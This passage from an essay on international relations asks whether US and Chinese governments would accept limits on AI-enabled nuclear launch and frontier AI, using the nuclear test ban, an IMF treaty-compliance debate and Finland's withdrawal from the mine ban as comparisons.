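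China's history includes a possible example. Kania cites research by Iain Johnston, which found that after Mao's death China was sometimes willing to sign arms control treaties that constrained its own forces. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests. The United States had carried out more than 1,000, so a complete ban preserved an American advantage in test data. China has not ratified the treaty but has announced no test since. A government that agreed to stop while it was behind might do so again, though China was also under diplomatic pressure to sign and already had a working deterrent.

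An agreement may also restrain a state that would have signed it anyway. Researchers have debated this using Article VIII, an International Monetary Fund rule under which members keep payments for trade and other current transactions free of restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that a fair test had to allow for the unobserved reasons that led states to accept the rule. After doing so, she found that the legal commitment had little effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed her statistics and her reasoning. They argued that a treaty can attract states that are already inclined to comply and still hold them to their promise later.

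If Simmons and Hopkins are right, a promise about AI that requires no sacrifice when it is made could become useful when the technology improves. An American or Chinese official who wanted to automate part of the launch decision in 2035 would have to explain why the country was breaking its promise. The effect would probably be weaker than in the case they studied, because the 2024 statement created no legal obligation and violations would be hard to detect.

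### Cost and attitude

One could accept all this evidence and still argue that governments have the same attitude to restraint on every issue. On this view, the United States and China accept a limit when they would give up little and refuse it when they would give up a lot. Nuclear launch and frontier capability would then differ only in how much a limit requires them to give up.

The international ban on anti-personnel mines seems to support this objection. Finland joined it in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines, so it had shown restraint even when that required a substantial sacrifice. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave. Swissinfo counts such withdrawals among the recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. The Finns may not have changed their minds about how cruel mines are, but it had become more dangerous to have none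 on a long border with Russia.

But a government's ranking of outcomes already takes into account what it would lose under each one. Finland changed its ranking when it decided that it would be worse off without mines than with them. Likewise, a government that refuses to limit frontier models because it would lose too much growth and military power ranks restraint lower on that issue than on nuclear launch. Differences in what governments would lose by accepting limits explain why their rankings vary by issue, so they are not evidence against the claim that the rankings vary. The objection succeeds only against the claim that governments feel a special attachment to restraint on certain issues.

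If every refusal is taken to show what a government prefers when restraint requires a large sacrifice, and every acceptance what it prefers when the sacrifice is small, no conduct could count against the claim. Evidence about the size of the sacrifice must therefore come from outside the decision itself, such as what the armed forces were developing, what companies were selling, or how officials described the technology among themselves. Such evidence exists for American frontier AI, where export controls have reduced sales and officials have openly sought a lead. There is much less of it for Chinese nuclear command.

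The claim can also be true even if there is little hope of cooperation. In the model, an agreement can change a government's conduct only if *c*, the government's net loss from using the technology, is between −*t* and *b*. With the numbers used earlier, *c* is above this range for automated launch and below it for frontier capability. It is within the range for biological safeguards and autonomous weapons, but the safeguards require a good deal of trust, and a limit on the weapons would need credible punishment for cheating.

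The benefits of frontier capability make governments want to limit it in rivals and reluctant to give it up themselves, so agreement is least likely where a limit would change the most. Better enforcement would not help there unless the governments first changed their view of the technology's benefits or dangers, which does happen. Downs and colleagues defended enforcement, but they thought that new technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics had together produced more cooperation between states than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.
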